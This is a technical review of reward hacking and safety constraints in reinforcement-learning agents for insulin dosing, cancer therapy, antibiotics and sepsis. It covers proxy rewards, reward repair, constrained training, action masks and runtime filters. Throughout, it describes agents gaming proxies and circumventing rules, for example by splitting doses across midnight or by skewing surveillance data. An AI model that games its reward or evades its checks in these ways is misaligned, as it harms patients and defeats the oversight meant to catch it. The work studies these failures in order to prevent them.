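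*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later reversed the roles, making cost the proxy and health risk the true objective. In the 2025 version, the proxy includes the cost of both insulin and hospital visits. This arrangement is more worrying because the agent saves money by harming the patient's health. If the price of visits covers only hypoglycaemia, as in Pan and colleagues' calculation, giving less insulin cuts the insulin bill and makes hypoglycaemia rarer, while the damage from high glucose adds nothing to the cost. Pan and colleagues' results on network size come from the original arrangement, so they do not show how a larger network would behave in the reversed one.

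### Proxies that track health until an agent optimises them

Almost any measure could serve as a reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues define what makes one a reasonable proxy. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation r with the true objective is above zero across the states and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as doctors' current practice. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does.

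This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible. Rewarding an agent for making patients ill would harm them, but illness is not a proxy for health. The definition also sets a clear threshold, since an agent that beats current practice is not reward hacking even if it falls short of the best possible treatment. The drawback is that a poor reference policy makes this threshold easy to meet. If the reference policy is continuous treatment, an agent that exhausts a cancer drug's effectiveness only slightly more slowly would not count as reward hacking.

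Cost met the definition in the insulin simulator because, under the reference policy, patients tended to be healthier when costs were lower. This correlation came from how that policy dosed, and it broke down once an agent sought the cheapest treatment. When nothing limited how far the agent could depart from the reference policy, its health score fell from −72,600 to −599,000 (closer to zero is better).

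### Why small dose changes add up

One common but imperfect remedy is to penalise an agent for acting differently from the reference policy. Developers of language models do this routinely, and it seems natural in medicine because it would keep each dose close to what a doctor would give. An invented example shows why it can fail.

Suppose a patient's glucose starts at 120 mg/dl and would rise by 1 mg/dl every five minutes without insulin. The reference policy gives a steady dose that exactly cancels the rise. The agent gives 5% less because its reward includes a penalty for insulin use.

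1. After five minutes, glucose is 0.05 mg/dl higher than it would have been, which no monitor would detect.
2. The agent makes 288 decisions a day, all with the same small shortfall, so after one day glucose is 14.4 mg/dl higher.
3. After ten days it is 144 mg/dl higher, at 264, well above the usual upper target of 180.
4. The dose never differed by more than 5%, so a penalty on changes in dose stays small throughout.
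5. The reference policy would never have let glucose reach 264, so a penalty on changes in the states the patient passes through becomes large.

Real glucose would not rise in a straight line, and a sensible controller would increase the dose as it rose, but Laidlaw and colleagues show the same pattern in the full simulator. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, yet its patient's typical glucose was far outside the healthy range.

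They therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state, or each combination of state and action. Their measure of the change, χ², is an average over what the new policy visits. It takes how many times more often the new policy visits each combination than the reference policy does, and subtracts 1. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of the standard deviation that each reward has under it. For example, let r be 0.8 and the proxy gain 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true objective improves by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If χ² is 1, the formula gives −0.25, and the agent may have made patients worse. The guarantee disappears entirely if the agent reaches a state that never occurs under the reference policy. The team also proves that no penalty of the usual kind on actions alone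 can give such a guarantee in general.

The table shows median health scores from five training runs in the insulin task, using χ² for every limit.

| Agent | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on cost, no limit | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, limit on changes in dose | −74.8 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, limit on changes in visited states | −54.7 |
| Trained on cost, limit on changes in states and doses together | −47.6 |
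| Trained directly on health risk | −43.4 |

Limiting doses alone prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference policy. Limiting both states and doses closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true objective, even though the reward was still based on cost. On the COVID-19 task, the best limit closed only about 21% of the corresponding gap.

These results are also best cases, because the team tried a range of strengths for each limit and reported the one with the best true score. A designer who needs a proxy can't calculate the true score, so they couldn't choose the strength this way. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, which someone would have to estimate from cases where doctors had judged the true outcome.

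In the insulin task, a glucose monitor shows the state that matters, but a PSA reading does not show how resistant a tumour is. An agent could keep PSA within its usual range while the tumour became steadily more resistant, and a limit on visited PSA levels would not detect the change. During training, the designer could apply the limit to the simulator's resistant-cell count instead.

The other difficulty is that preserving a drug may require unusual states. Gallagher and colleagues' agent let the tumour grow back to about 83% of its starting size before treating. Continuous treatment would not allow that regrowth while the drug still worked. If continuous treatment were the reference policy, a strict limit would rule out the breaks that delay progression. AT50 would be a better reference here because it already lets the tumour regrow.

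### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Keeping an agent near familiar states leaves the faulty reward in place, so the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released in October 2025 changes the reward. A designer writes a proxy and trains an agent on it. Someone then compares pairs of treatment courses, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and chooses the better of each pair. A neural network learns from these choices a correction that is added to the proxy, and the cycle repeats with a newly trained agent.

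Two penalties keep the correction small. When the original proxy already ranked a pair of courses correctly, the first penalty pushes the correction towards zero for both. When the proxy ranked them wrongly, the second pushes the correction towards zero for the better course, so the network mostly lowers the reward for the worse one. This suits typical reward hacking, in which the proxy rewards bad behaviour too highly. The penalties fade as comparisons accumulate, in case the proxy has a different fault.

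In the insulin task, each round compared each of 39 courses from the agent with each of 39 from the reference policy, giving 1,521 comparisons. After two rounds, or 3,042 comparisons, the repaired reward produced a substantially better policy than any of the alternatives, which included learning a reward from comparisons alone and limiting visited states without changing the reward. In repeat experiments with nine training runs per method, no alternative did significantly better than the repaired reward after the first round of comparisons in any of the four tasks. The reference policy did not have to be good, as one with random settings worked about as well.

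However, a program made these comparisons, not a person. It chose between courses using the true health score, with some random noise. At one minute per pair, 3,042 comparisons would take an expert about 51 hours, and the expert might be less consistent than the program. In a small test world, the repaired rewards worked less well when the team doubled the noise, so that a pair the program had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

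When the team trained new insulin agents on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, the agents' health scores eventually fell. The reward probably still had faults that a more thoroughly trained agent could exploit. In the same small test world, the repair method failed when it started from a random reward, because it needs a proxy that is at least partly right.

Using this repair method for drug resistance would require comparing longer stretches of treatment. To save computer memory, the team cut each insulin course into pieces of just under a week, which is long enough to reveal poor glucose control. After a week of cancer treatment, a tumour would be shrinking under heavy dosing but larger under adaptive therapy. An expert who saw only that week might choose heavy dosing every time, and the repair would then make the reward worse. The expert would need to see either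 courses that run until the drug fails or the simulator's count of resistant cells.

### Rewarding an agent for biased surveillance

Errors in surveillance data would carry over into the antibiotic simulator's optional community term, so an agent could get a higher reward by causing resistance where surveillance misses it. This is an inference, because the published experiments set that term's weight to zero and so did not test it.

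A small bias can be enough to change the agent's decision, as the earlier example of a low-risk patient shows. Prescribing gave the agent an immediate gain of 0.2 and discounted later losses of 0.09, so a resistance penalty of 0.12 was enough to make it withhold the drug. Now suppose that the penalty depends on surveillance that detects only half of the new resistance. The penalty falls to 0.06 and the total loss to 0.15, so the agent prescribes. It would also prescribe if surveillance missed just over 8% of the new resistance.

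Bias that differs between drugs could be worse. If laboratories test routinely for resistance to one antibiotic and rarely for resistance to another, an agent could reduce its penalty by switching patients to the rarely tested drug. Reported resistance would fall, and the hospital might conclude that the policy was working while resistance was making the second drug ineffective.

The agent in this simulator only chooses treatments, but an agent that also ordered tests could influence the reports directly. Riachi and colleagues warn that such an agent might skip regular blood tests to avoid receiving evidence of a worsening infection. Similarly, an agent penalized for reported resistance might order fewer laboratory cultures, leaving doctors with less information for choosing the next drug.

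### Checks a designer can run

The easiest way to check a reward doesn't require training an agent. The designer writes down a few policies that any doctor would reject, such as never treating, always giving the maximum dose or discharging everyone on the second day, and calculates the reward each would earn. If one of them scores higher than a sensible schedule, the reward needs changing. It helps to repeat the calculation for different kinds of patient, including those with slow-growing tumours.

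The designer can then train agents on the proxy and plot the true objective beside it. In a simulator, the true objective can include the number of resistant cells left at the end. Since Pan and colleagues found sudden drops in the true objective as networks grew, the tests should include larger networks and longer training than planned for actual use.

A strong correlation between the proxy and the true objective is not a reliable sign that an agent has avoided reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across whole runs, and in most of the tasks they examined it was still clearly positive after training, even where reward hacking had occurred. It is safer to compare the agent's true score with that of the reference policy.

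Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence. Riachi and colleagues discuss a study of ventilated patients in which one agent used reward weights inferred from doctors' decisions and another weighted every part of the reward equally. The weights were very different, yet the agents matched doctors' sedative doses 54.2% and 53.5% of the time. The designer can find out whether the weights matter by varying them, seeing which patients' treatment changes, and asking doctors and patients about those cases.

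Checks on a treatment agent's behaviour should compare the states patients pass through as well as the doses. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one of five traffic and COVID-19 tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

The designer should also measure resistance in a way the agent can't manipulate. A hospital could test a random sample of patients on a fixed schedule and leave those results out of the reward. If resistance falls in the data used for the reward but not in the random sample, the agent has probably changed what the hospital measures rather than reduced resistance.

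## Turning clinical and ethical limits into constraints

Even a well-designed reward lets an agent trade one outcome for another. Doctors and patients may refuse some trades, such as permanent kidney damage in return for a slightly smaller tumour. They can set limits in advance, but a designer has to translate each limit into a constraint the agent cannot learn to trade away. The evidence on how to do this comes from simulations and hospital records, mostly of sepsis patients, not from trials.

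### What people may want to fix in advance

Six kinds of limit matter for the treatments in question:

- Maximum dose: the most of a drug that a patient may take at once or in a day.
- Toxicity: harm that builds up over a course of treatment, such as nerve damage from chemotherapy.
- Tumour burden: a size that the tumour must not exceed.
- Reserve antibiotics: drugs that hospitals hold back for infections that resist the alternatives. The World Health Organization publishes a list of them.
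- The right to treatment: a guarantee that a sufficiently ill patient gets a drug, whatever that does to resistance.
- Human approval: decisions that the agent may propose but not carry out.

Software can check a dose against a maximum before anyone gives it. Toxicity is harder to limit because the harm from one more dose depends on all the earlier ones. Tumour burden is harder still, because the agent can influence it but cannot set it directly, and the tumour can pass the limit between two visits. The right to treatment sets a minimum, unlike most of the other constraints. Without it, an agent that prescribes antibiotics could satisfy every limit on drug use by never treating anyone.

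### Today's patient and later patients

Limits on antibiotic use can conflict with the right to treatment. The simulated agents that withheld antibiotics from low-risk patients earned a higher total reward, although more than half of those patients had a bacterial infection. The total reward does not show whether a hospital could ethically justify such a policy.

The dispute over withholding antibiotics to limit resistance is about patients whom the drug would probably help. In many other cases, withholding the drug is also better for the patient. For example, an antibiotic does nothing for a cold, can cause side effects, and may leave the patient carrying resistant bacteria.

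One reason to withhold an antibiotic is that patients share its effectiveness. In Colman and colleagues' model, doctors who each considered only their own patients ended up with a drug that helped nobody. An antibiotic may end one patient's sore throat a day sooner, while resistance may leave a later patient with a bloodstream infection that no drug can treat. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon judges a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and writers on antibiotic stewardship have applied his test. By that test, the patient with the sore throat has a much weaker objection to restraint than the patient who may die has to unrestricted prescribing. This argument compares two individuals, so it does not rely on adding up small benefits to thousands of later patients. Fairness also supports restraint, since the drug still works for today's patient partly because doctors withheld it from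 earlier ones.

The case for treating starts from the doctor's duty to the patient, who trusts the advice to be in their interest. If patients suspect otherwise, they may exaggerate their symptoms or buy antibiotics elsewhere. An untreated patient also bears a definite risk without having agreed to it. The benefit to others is much less certain, because resistance also depends on other hospitals, other countries and farms, so withholding one course may save nobody. The case is strongest when the infection could be severe, because sepsis can kill within hours, before laboratory results arrive.

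Whether the doctor should wait therefore depends largely on what happens if waiting is a mistake. The argument for restraint is persuasive when the patient can come back in two days and start treatment then, since waiting usually causes only some discomfort. But a small and uncertain contribution to resistance is a poor reason to withhold the drug if the delay could kill the patient or cause lasting damage. A hospital could constrain the agent to recommend waiting only for mild illness and only with a follow-up visit, and never to recommend withholding treatment above a set level of severity.

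Someone has to set that level. A developer who chooses the weight on resistance in a reward already sets it, but has no authority over the patients it affects. An individual doctor has that authority but faces the conflict that Colman and colleagues describe. A hospital's antibiotic stewardship committee is a better choice, provided it works within national guidelines, because resistance spreads between hospitals and no single hospital represents everyone affected. Patients should also have a say, because some will go without treatment.

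The bioethicists Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed conditions for setting fair limits on care. The responsible body should publish its reasons, rely on reasons that the people affected can accept as relevant, hear appeals, and make sure everyone follows the process. For an agent, this means the severity threshold should appear in a public document as well as in the code, and a doctor should be able to override it for an individual patient and record why.

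### When a gain outweighs a penalty

The simplest way to encode a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent crosses it. Suppose a dose above the permitted maximum would add 12 points to the agent's reward by shrinking the tumour faster, and the designer sets a penalty of 10. The agent still gains 2 points by giving the dose, so training teaches it to exceed the maximum.

A penalty of 13 would stop it here. But another patient's tumour may respond so well that the same dose adds 15, and the agent would then cross the limit for that patient. To set a safe penalty, the designer would need to know the largest gain possible for any patient. A huge penalty, such as 1,000, avoids that problem but can disrupt training, because a single violation outweighs everything else in the score and the agent may learn to avoid useful doses too.

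A hard exclusion limits the agent to the permitted doses, whether the forbidden dose would have added 12 points or 1,000. But a patient who would actually have benefited from the forbidden dose cannot have it.

Penalties suit limits that people are willing to trade for other benefits. Most patients would accept an extra clinic visit if it helped them enough, so a penalty that reflects how much they mind the visit is reasonable.

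### A budget for harm that builds up

For cumulative harm, a designer can use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of one or more costs within set budgets:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, γ is the discount factor, d is the budget and E is the average over patients and chance events. An oncologist can set a budget in units of toxicity without deciding how many points of reward each unit is worth. Discounting shrinks later costs as well as later rewards, so a designer who cares equally about early and late toxicity should leave the costs undiscounted.

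The usual way to train such an agent is to subtract μ × cₜ from its reward at each step, where μ is a multiplier that changes during training. After each round, the training program measures the policy's average total cost C and updates the multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − d))

The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier μ changes. μ rises when the policy goes over budget, so the cost is penalized more heavily in the next round, and falls when the policy stays under budget.

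In this example, each use of the dose that adds 12 points counts as 1 toward a budget of 0.1 per patient. η is 1, and the multiplier starts at 10.

1. The dose still pays, so the agent gives it to every patient. The average cost is 1, which is 0.9 over budget, and the multiplier rises to 10.9.
2. The same happens in the next two rounds, which take the multiplier to 11.8 and then 12.7.
3. The dose now loses 0.7 points, so the agent stops giving it. The average cost is 0.1 under budget, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 per round.
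4. At 11.9 the dose pays again. The agent gives it for one round, and the multiplier jumps to 12.8.

From then on, the agent gives the dose in one round out of ten, so the average cost matches the budget. The multiplier stays close to 12, the gain that the designer could not have known in advance. But the budget still allows the dose for a tenth of patients, and an average can also hide severe toxicity in a few of them.

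Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this approach to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records. They treat training as a contest between a policy that adjusts to raise the score and an opponent that adjusts to lower it. They prove that the result is close to the best policy within the budget if the offline learning algorithm is good enough. In tests, however, policies can still exceed their limits. The method in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su and colleagues, 2025) failed to satisfy its safety constraints in 3 of 38 tasks.

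### Exclusions during training and filters afterwards

Designers usually enforce a hard exclusion with action masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses. Suppose an agent would give drug A with probability 0.5, give drug B with probability 0.3, and pause with probability 0.2. The patient had drug A last week, and the protocol requires three weeks between doses. The mask removes drug A and rescales the probability of giving drug B to 0.6 and of pausing to 0.4.

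*Clinically informed deep reinforcement learning for adaptive sequential multi-drug therapy* (Li, Chenxi and colleagues, 2024) uses masking to keep a bladder cancer controller within real-world clinical constraints. The controller schedules two kinds of treatment for virtual patients. One blocks FGFR3, a receptor that drives growth in some bladder cancers, and the other uses antibodies to carry a toxic drug to the cancer cells. UroToday's *BCANTT 2025* (2025), a conference report apparently on the same project, describes the constraints as affecting which drugs are chosen and when they are given. The simulator tracks the tumour's genetic make-up and how drugs spread into it from the blood.

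The controller can also use circulating tumour DNA, fragments that cancer cells release into the blood. Unlike total tumour size, these can reveal which genetic types of cell are growing. Li and colleagues varied how often the virtual patients were tested for this DNA and found that including the test improved the agent's predictions and adjustments. In simulation, the agent's schedules delayed progression for longer than standard protocols did, with one drug and with several. To measure how much the constraints reduce this benefit, the team would still have to train the same agent without the mask and compare the two.

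After training, a runtime filter checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that breaks a rule. A hospital can add one to a finished agent and update it when guidelines change. Filters can also catch problems the designer did not foresee in training, such as a new allergy in the patient's record.

But a filter can make a policy worse if the policy was trained without it. Suppose an agent trained with doses of up to 3 units has learned to wait four days and then give all 3. If a filter cuts that dose to 2, the treatment is both late and weak. An agent trained with a maximum of 2 could have learned to start earlier. It therefore makes sense to train with the limit and also check it at runtime. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, propose this combination to keep an agent within established medical guidelines.

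Some filters block an action if it would make a later violation unavoidable. This requires a model of how the patient will respond, and the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of measurements grows. If a filter cannot determine whether to block an action, it can pass the case to a doctor.

When human approval is required, the filter blocks everything until someone agrees. A weaker arrangement lets the agent only give advice. The agent in *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) warns doctors when a patient's condition passes a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its advice is based on its own estimates of how patients will fare, so a wrong estimate could produce a wrong warning or none. A fixed list of forbidden drug combinations doesn't depend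 on such estimates, but it can't adapt to the patient.

### Limits that must hold between visits

A mask can block a dose, but it cannot directly stop a tumour from growing or a patient's blood pressure from falling before the next check. One solution is a safety margin. Suppose a tumour must not exceed 120% of its starting size and could grow by up to 25% a month. If the next visit is in a month, the doctor can safely leave the tumour untreated only if it is now at or below 96%, because 96 × 1.25 = 120. If the next visit is in two months, the threshold drops to about 77%.

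Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, build this idea into an agent that chooses both the treatment and the time until the next check, with a cap on the number of checks. They define a function g that is zero or less when the patient is safe, and require at each check that

g(x) + L × h(x, δ) ≤ 0

where x is the patient's current state, δ is the time until the next check, h is an upper bound on how far the state could drift by then, and L converts that drift into a change in g. A longer gap needs a larger margin, so the agent can wait longer only when the patient is further from danger. The team proves that meeting this condition at each check keeps the patient safe throughout, with a chosen probability. For a 95% chance over eight checks, each check's condition may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/16,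 or about 0.3%.

In practice, nobody knows h exactly. Wang and colleagues propose estimating it from how much patients' measurements changed between checks. This estimate misses any patient who got worse and recovered in between. In their experiments, they used a constant margin because one that varied with the patient and the gap between checks made training unstable.

They tested the agents on a simulator of one sepsis patient, built from hospital records. The patient counted as safe if blood lactate stayed within a limit of 8.5 mmol/L from hour 20 onwards. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and healthy people usually have less than 2 mmol/L, so a "safe" patient could still be very ill. Each figure below covers 500 simulated courses of eight checks.

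| Training method | Safe courses, timing chosen by agent | Safe courses, evenly spaced checks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, with safety constraint | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| PCPO, with safety constraint | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC, no constraint | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The constraint had almost no effect when the checks were evenly spaced, and flexible timing did little without the constraint. When the patient's condition called for stronger treatment, one of the two successful agents, CPO, increased it 88% of the time, while the other, PCPO, did so only 16% of the time. Both stayed within the lactate limit, but a doctor would want to know why they differed so much.

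Extra checks are harder to arrange in cancer treatment, so Ma and colleagues shortened treatment courses instead. A clinic that cannot add visits has to use a larger margin. In adaptive therapy, that means treating the tumour at a smaller size, which can bring resistance sooner.

### Constraints learned from doctors' decisions

Doctors follow many unwritten rules, which inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer from their decisions. The method trains an agent on the reward, compares its treatment with the doctors', and assigns a cost to whatever the agent does that doctors avoid. It then retrains the agent with that cost and repeats the comparison. If an agent doubles a drug's dose overnight to gain reward and doctors almost never do, the method infers a constraint against sudden increases.

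Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, apply this to hospital records to prevent excessive doses and abrupt dose changes. Agents can choose these because they overlook common-sense limits. The model uses the patient's treatment history because a dose that looks normal alone can be an abrupt jump from the previous one. Hospital records contain few examples of very unsafe treatment, so the team also trained a model to generate some.

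Fang and colleagues argue against fixed dose thresholds. When they tried them for vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, the agent's doses fell to about zero, possibly because the penalty was the same whether or not the patient needed a high dose. The easiest way to avoid the penalty was then to avoid the drug, and withholding it could kill a patient in septic shock. The result is a good argument for pairing a maximum dose with a minimum level of care, and for letting the threshold depend on the patient. It is a weaker argument against hard exclusions, because an absolute ceiling would allow every dose below it without penalty.

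Learned constraints also copy doctors' habits. Doctors may avoid a treatment because it is dangerous, or because it is expensive, unfamiliar or out of stock, and the records do not always show which. In cancer, most records come from continuous treatment, so the method might infer that pausing an effective drug is unsafe and forbid adaptive therapy. In antibiotic prescribing, it could not learn a rule against overuse from the records of doctors who overuse antibiotics, so people have to set any limits meant to change current practice.

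### Keeping a policy close to recorded treatment

An agent that learns from records can also recommend a treatment that no similar patient ever received, and its prediction of the outcome is then little more than a guess. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) combine a limit on such treatments with ordinary safety limits. They tested the method on records of 18,923 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis.

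Every four hours, the agent chooses an amount of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor dose. It observes 13 features of the patient, such as oxygen levels, urine output and age. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, in which higher numbers mean worse organ failure. Improvements therefore count for much more in patients who are already doing well. Lowering a score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while lowering it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.01. Protecting the sickest patients therefore depends largely on the safety limits, which require blood oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour. In training, each limit becomes a constraint cost with a set maximum.

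The second limit uses a classifier that the team calls a guardian. It works in four steps:

1. The program estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and treatment.
2. It sets a density threshold so that only a small chosen share of the recorded combinations fall below it.
3. During training, each combination below the threshold costs 1.
4. The agent has to keep the expected total of these costs within a small budget, β.

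The budget covers the patient's state as well as the dose because a series of ordinary-looking doses can lead to a state that the records do not cover, as Yan and colleagues explain in their conference slides. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same weakness in limits on insulin doses alone.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The main guarantee is that the patient's state and treatment stay within the region that the records support for a set number of steps, with a probability of at least 1 − δ − β, where δ is the chance that the classifier has drawn the region wrongly. If δ and β are both 5%, this probability is at least 90%.

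The preprint's appendix contains an error in the formula for δ. It prints the first expression below as an upper bound, but its own proof arrives at the second:

- As printed: exp(−2N²(α′ − α))
- From the proof: exp(−2N(α′ − α)²)

N is the number of recorded combinations, α is the share of them that the ideal region leaves out, and α′ is the slightly larger share that the fitted region may leave out. If α′ − α is 0.01 and δ is 5%, the printed version requires 13 recorded combinations, while the version from the proof requires about 15,000. The sepsis dataset meets the higher figure, but a small cancer trial would not.

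Even the corrected formula assumes independent samples, but successive four-hour readings from one patient are not independent. The proof also infers that the fitted region lies inside the ideal one because its volume is no larger, which does not follow without a further argument. It also assumes that every combination in the supported region appears in the records above some minimum density, an assumption described in the appendix as strong in general.

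A second guarantee is that the policy meets its safety limits and comes close to the best possible policy with a probability of at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, which is 70% when β and δ are both 5%. It requires the designer to tighten the limits by the possible error in the patient model, and the bound on this error grows very quickly with the number of features. With 13 features and two treatments, the bound contains the term 1/√(N × h²⁸), where N is the number of readings and h is a smoothing width. If h is 0.5, even 378,000 readings (20 for each stay) make that term about 27, which is far too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. The theory explains why the method might work, but it doesn't guarantee that this sepsis policy is safe or close to the best possible.

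#### The sepsis results

The table gives mortality estimated by a model of patients and the share of decisions in which the agent's treatment was close to the doctor's. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is a standard offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records.

| Policy | Estimated mortality | Close to doctor's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | 6.32% | – |
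| CQL | 4.86% | 78.9% |
| CQL with guardian | 5.53% | 90.9% |
| Model-based agent, safety limits only | None reported | About 0% |
| Model-based agent, guardian only | 2.32% | 57.1% |
| Model-based agent, guardian and safety limits | 1.38% | 54.9% |

The agent with safety limits but no guardian reduced the number of unsafe oxygen and urine readings in the model, but its treatment almost never resembled a doctor's. Its vasopressor dose changed about 12 times as much between steps as doctors' doses did. It met its limits only in the model, by using treatments for which the model had almost no evidence. With the guardian added, its dose changes were about as large as the doctors'.

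The guardian can also lower measured performance. Adding it to CQL raised estimated mortality by about 0.7 percentage points while bringing treatment closer to the doctors'. The lower estimate for CQL without the guardian may be less reliable, because that policy more often reached states outside the records.

Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality and a 51% increase in reward compared with doctors' decisions. These are model estimates, and no patient received the agent's treatment. The model predicts what happens next by finding similar patients in the records, and the team used it both to train the agent and to estimate mortality. If the model overestimates a treatment's benefit, the agent can learn to prefer that treatment, and the evaluation can then overstate the agent's performance. A fairer test needs separate data and off-policy evaluation, which estimates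 from past decisions how a new policy would have performed.

A guardian fitted mostly to records of continuous cancer treatment would keep the agent from choosing the long treatment pauses used in adaptive therapy. The AT50 trial could add records of only 17 men.

### Matching the limit to the encoding

The best encoding depends mainly on whether software can check the limit before acting and whether people would accept any exceptions.

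| Limit | Suitable encoding | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | Hard exclusion in training, checked again by a runtime filter | Benefit for patients who need and could tolerate more |
| Toxicity | Cost budget, plus an exclusion once a patient reaches a personal maximum | Less treatment late in the course |
| Tumour burden | Safety margin at each visit | Earlier treatment, which removes sensitive cells and may bring resistance sooner |
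| Reserve antibiotics | Hard exclusion that an authorised doctor can lift | Delay for patients who need the drug at once |
| Right to treatment | Exclusion of "withhold" above a set severity | More resistance for later patients |
| Human approval | Runtime filter that waits for a decision | Staff time and slower treatment |
| Unwritten clinical rules | Constraint learned from records, reviewed by doctors | Loss of useful treatments that doctors have rarely tried |

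Nobody has measured how much most of these limits worsen results in drug-resistance problems. A designer could do so in a simulator by training the same agent with and without each limit and comparing time to progression, toxicity and the number of resistant cells. If a limit makes results much worse, the people who set it can decide whether to keep it. The designer should not relax it to improve the score.

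Hard limits can also conflict. Suppose a patient has severe sepsis, and the only drug likely to work is a reserve antibiotic. The right to treatment rules out withholding the drug, but the reserve rule forbids giving it without approval, and the doctor who could approve it is busy with another emergency. The agent then has no permitted action. The people who set the limits need to decide beforehand which one takes priority, for example by allowing a first dose while the hospital finds someone to review the case. Designers can look for such conflicts before training by having the simulator list every patient state in which the combined rules permit no action.

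## How a policy can satisfy a constraint and still harm patients

Suppose a hospital limits a drug to 100 mg per calendar day. An agent could give 100 mg at 11 p.m. and another 100 mg at 1 a.m., so that the patient gets 200 mg in two hours while each day's total stays within the limit. Anyone checking the daily totals would notice if the agent gave 120 mg in one day, but this schedule would pass the same check.

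Those two late-night doses are an example of circumvention, in which optimisation produces harmful behaviour that a rule doesn't prohibit. This can happen without any intent, because training raises the reward as far as the constraint permits. If a harmful dose earns reward and the constraint does not count it, the agent is likely to learn to give it. Reward hacking is similar, but the fault is in the reward rather than the constraint.

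An audit has to distinguish overrides from both violations and circumvention. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that clinicians who accept, modify, delay or ignore advice create a joint policy with the system. Unless the hospital records both the dose the agent proposed and the dose the patient received, nobody can tell whether harm came from a gap in the rule or from a doctor's decision.

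The evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, not from patients treated by an agent. Two of the failures below have appeared in simulated treatment agents: a good average that hides a few badly affected patients, and a limit that the agent meets only according to a faulty model. Researchers have seen safe rounds cancel out unsafe ones in constrained learning more generally. The arithmetic shows that an agent can also exploit yes-or-no thresholds or shift from one drug to another, but nobody seems to have demonstrated either in a treatment agent.

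### An average that hides a few patients

A constrained Markov decision process usually limits the expected cost, which is an average over patients. Suppose toxicity runs from 0 to 1 and its mean must not exceed 0.05. A policy meets that limit if one patient in ten has a toxicity of 0.5 and the rest have none. Training can push the agent towards such a policy if heavy dosing earns the most reward in one particular tenth of patients, because the agent then maximises its reward by concentrating all the permitted toxicity in them.

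The harm is visible in the full distribution of toxicity across patients. Here the worst-affected tenth has an average toxicity of 0.5, and a designer could limit that average as well as the mean for all patients.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which this kind of average matters. It has a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients, fitted to hospital records. An agent makes 20 treatment decisions over 96 hours. The safety cost at each decision is the number of limits the patient is breaching, out of three: a maximum vasopressor dose, blood lactate of 4 mmol/L, and a minimum oxygen saturation of 88%. Constrained agents must keep the average cost at or below 0.1. Because training also averages over simulated courses, a policy would comply if one course in ten breached one limit at every decision and the others never breached any.

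The team tested agents on 70 patients left out of the shared training. With one constrained agent, trained for the whole population and making evenly spaced decisions, patients' peak lactate averaged 2.76 mmol/L, well below the limit, but patients spent an average of 10.4 hours above it. The share of time in the safe range averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, about 31 points, so most patients must have been safe almost throughout while a few were unsafe for most of the four days.

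Wang and colleagues report that a small number of patients who started with high lactate account for most of the variation, so their illness may explain the excess as much as the policy does. The constraint helped when the team trained an agent on a patient's own simulator. With evenly spaced decisions, time in the safe range rose from 93.2% to 97.5% with one algorithm and from 91.1% to 97.7% with another. The constraint did not consistently improve safety for agents trained for groups or for the whole population. These agents may have met the average limit in the model used for training and then broken it in patients who differed from that model. That would be a plain violation, but the results do not distinguish it from circumvention.

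A policy can also leave a patient worse off even when no one exceeds a toxicity limit. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients who each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery every time gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. Choosing surgery first and medication second lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to a quarter. Li, Wu and Shi propose subtracting a penalty for this harm rate from the reward.

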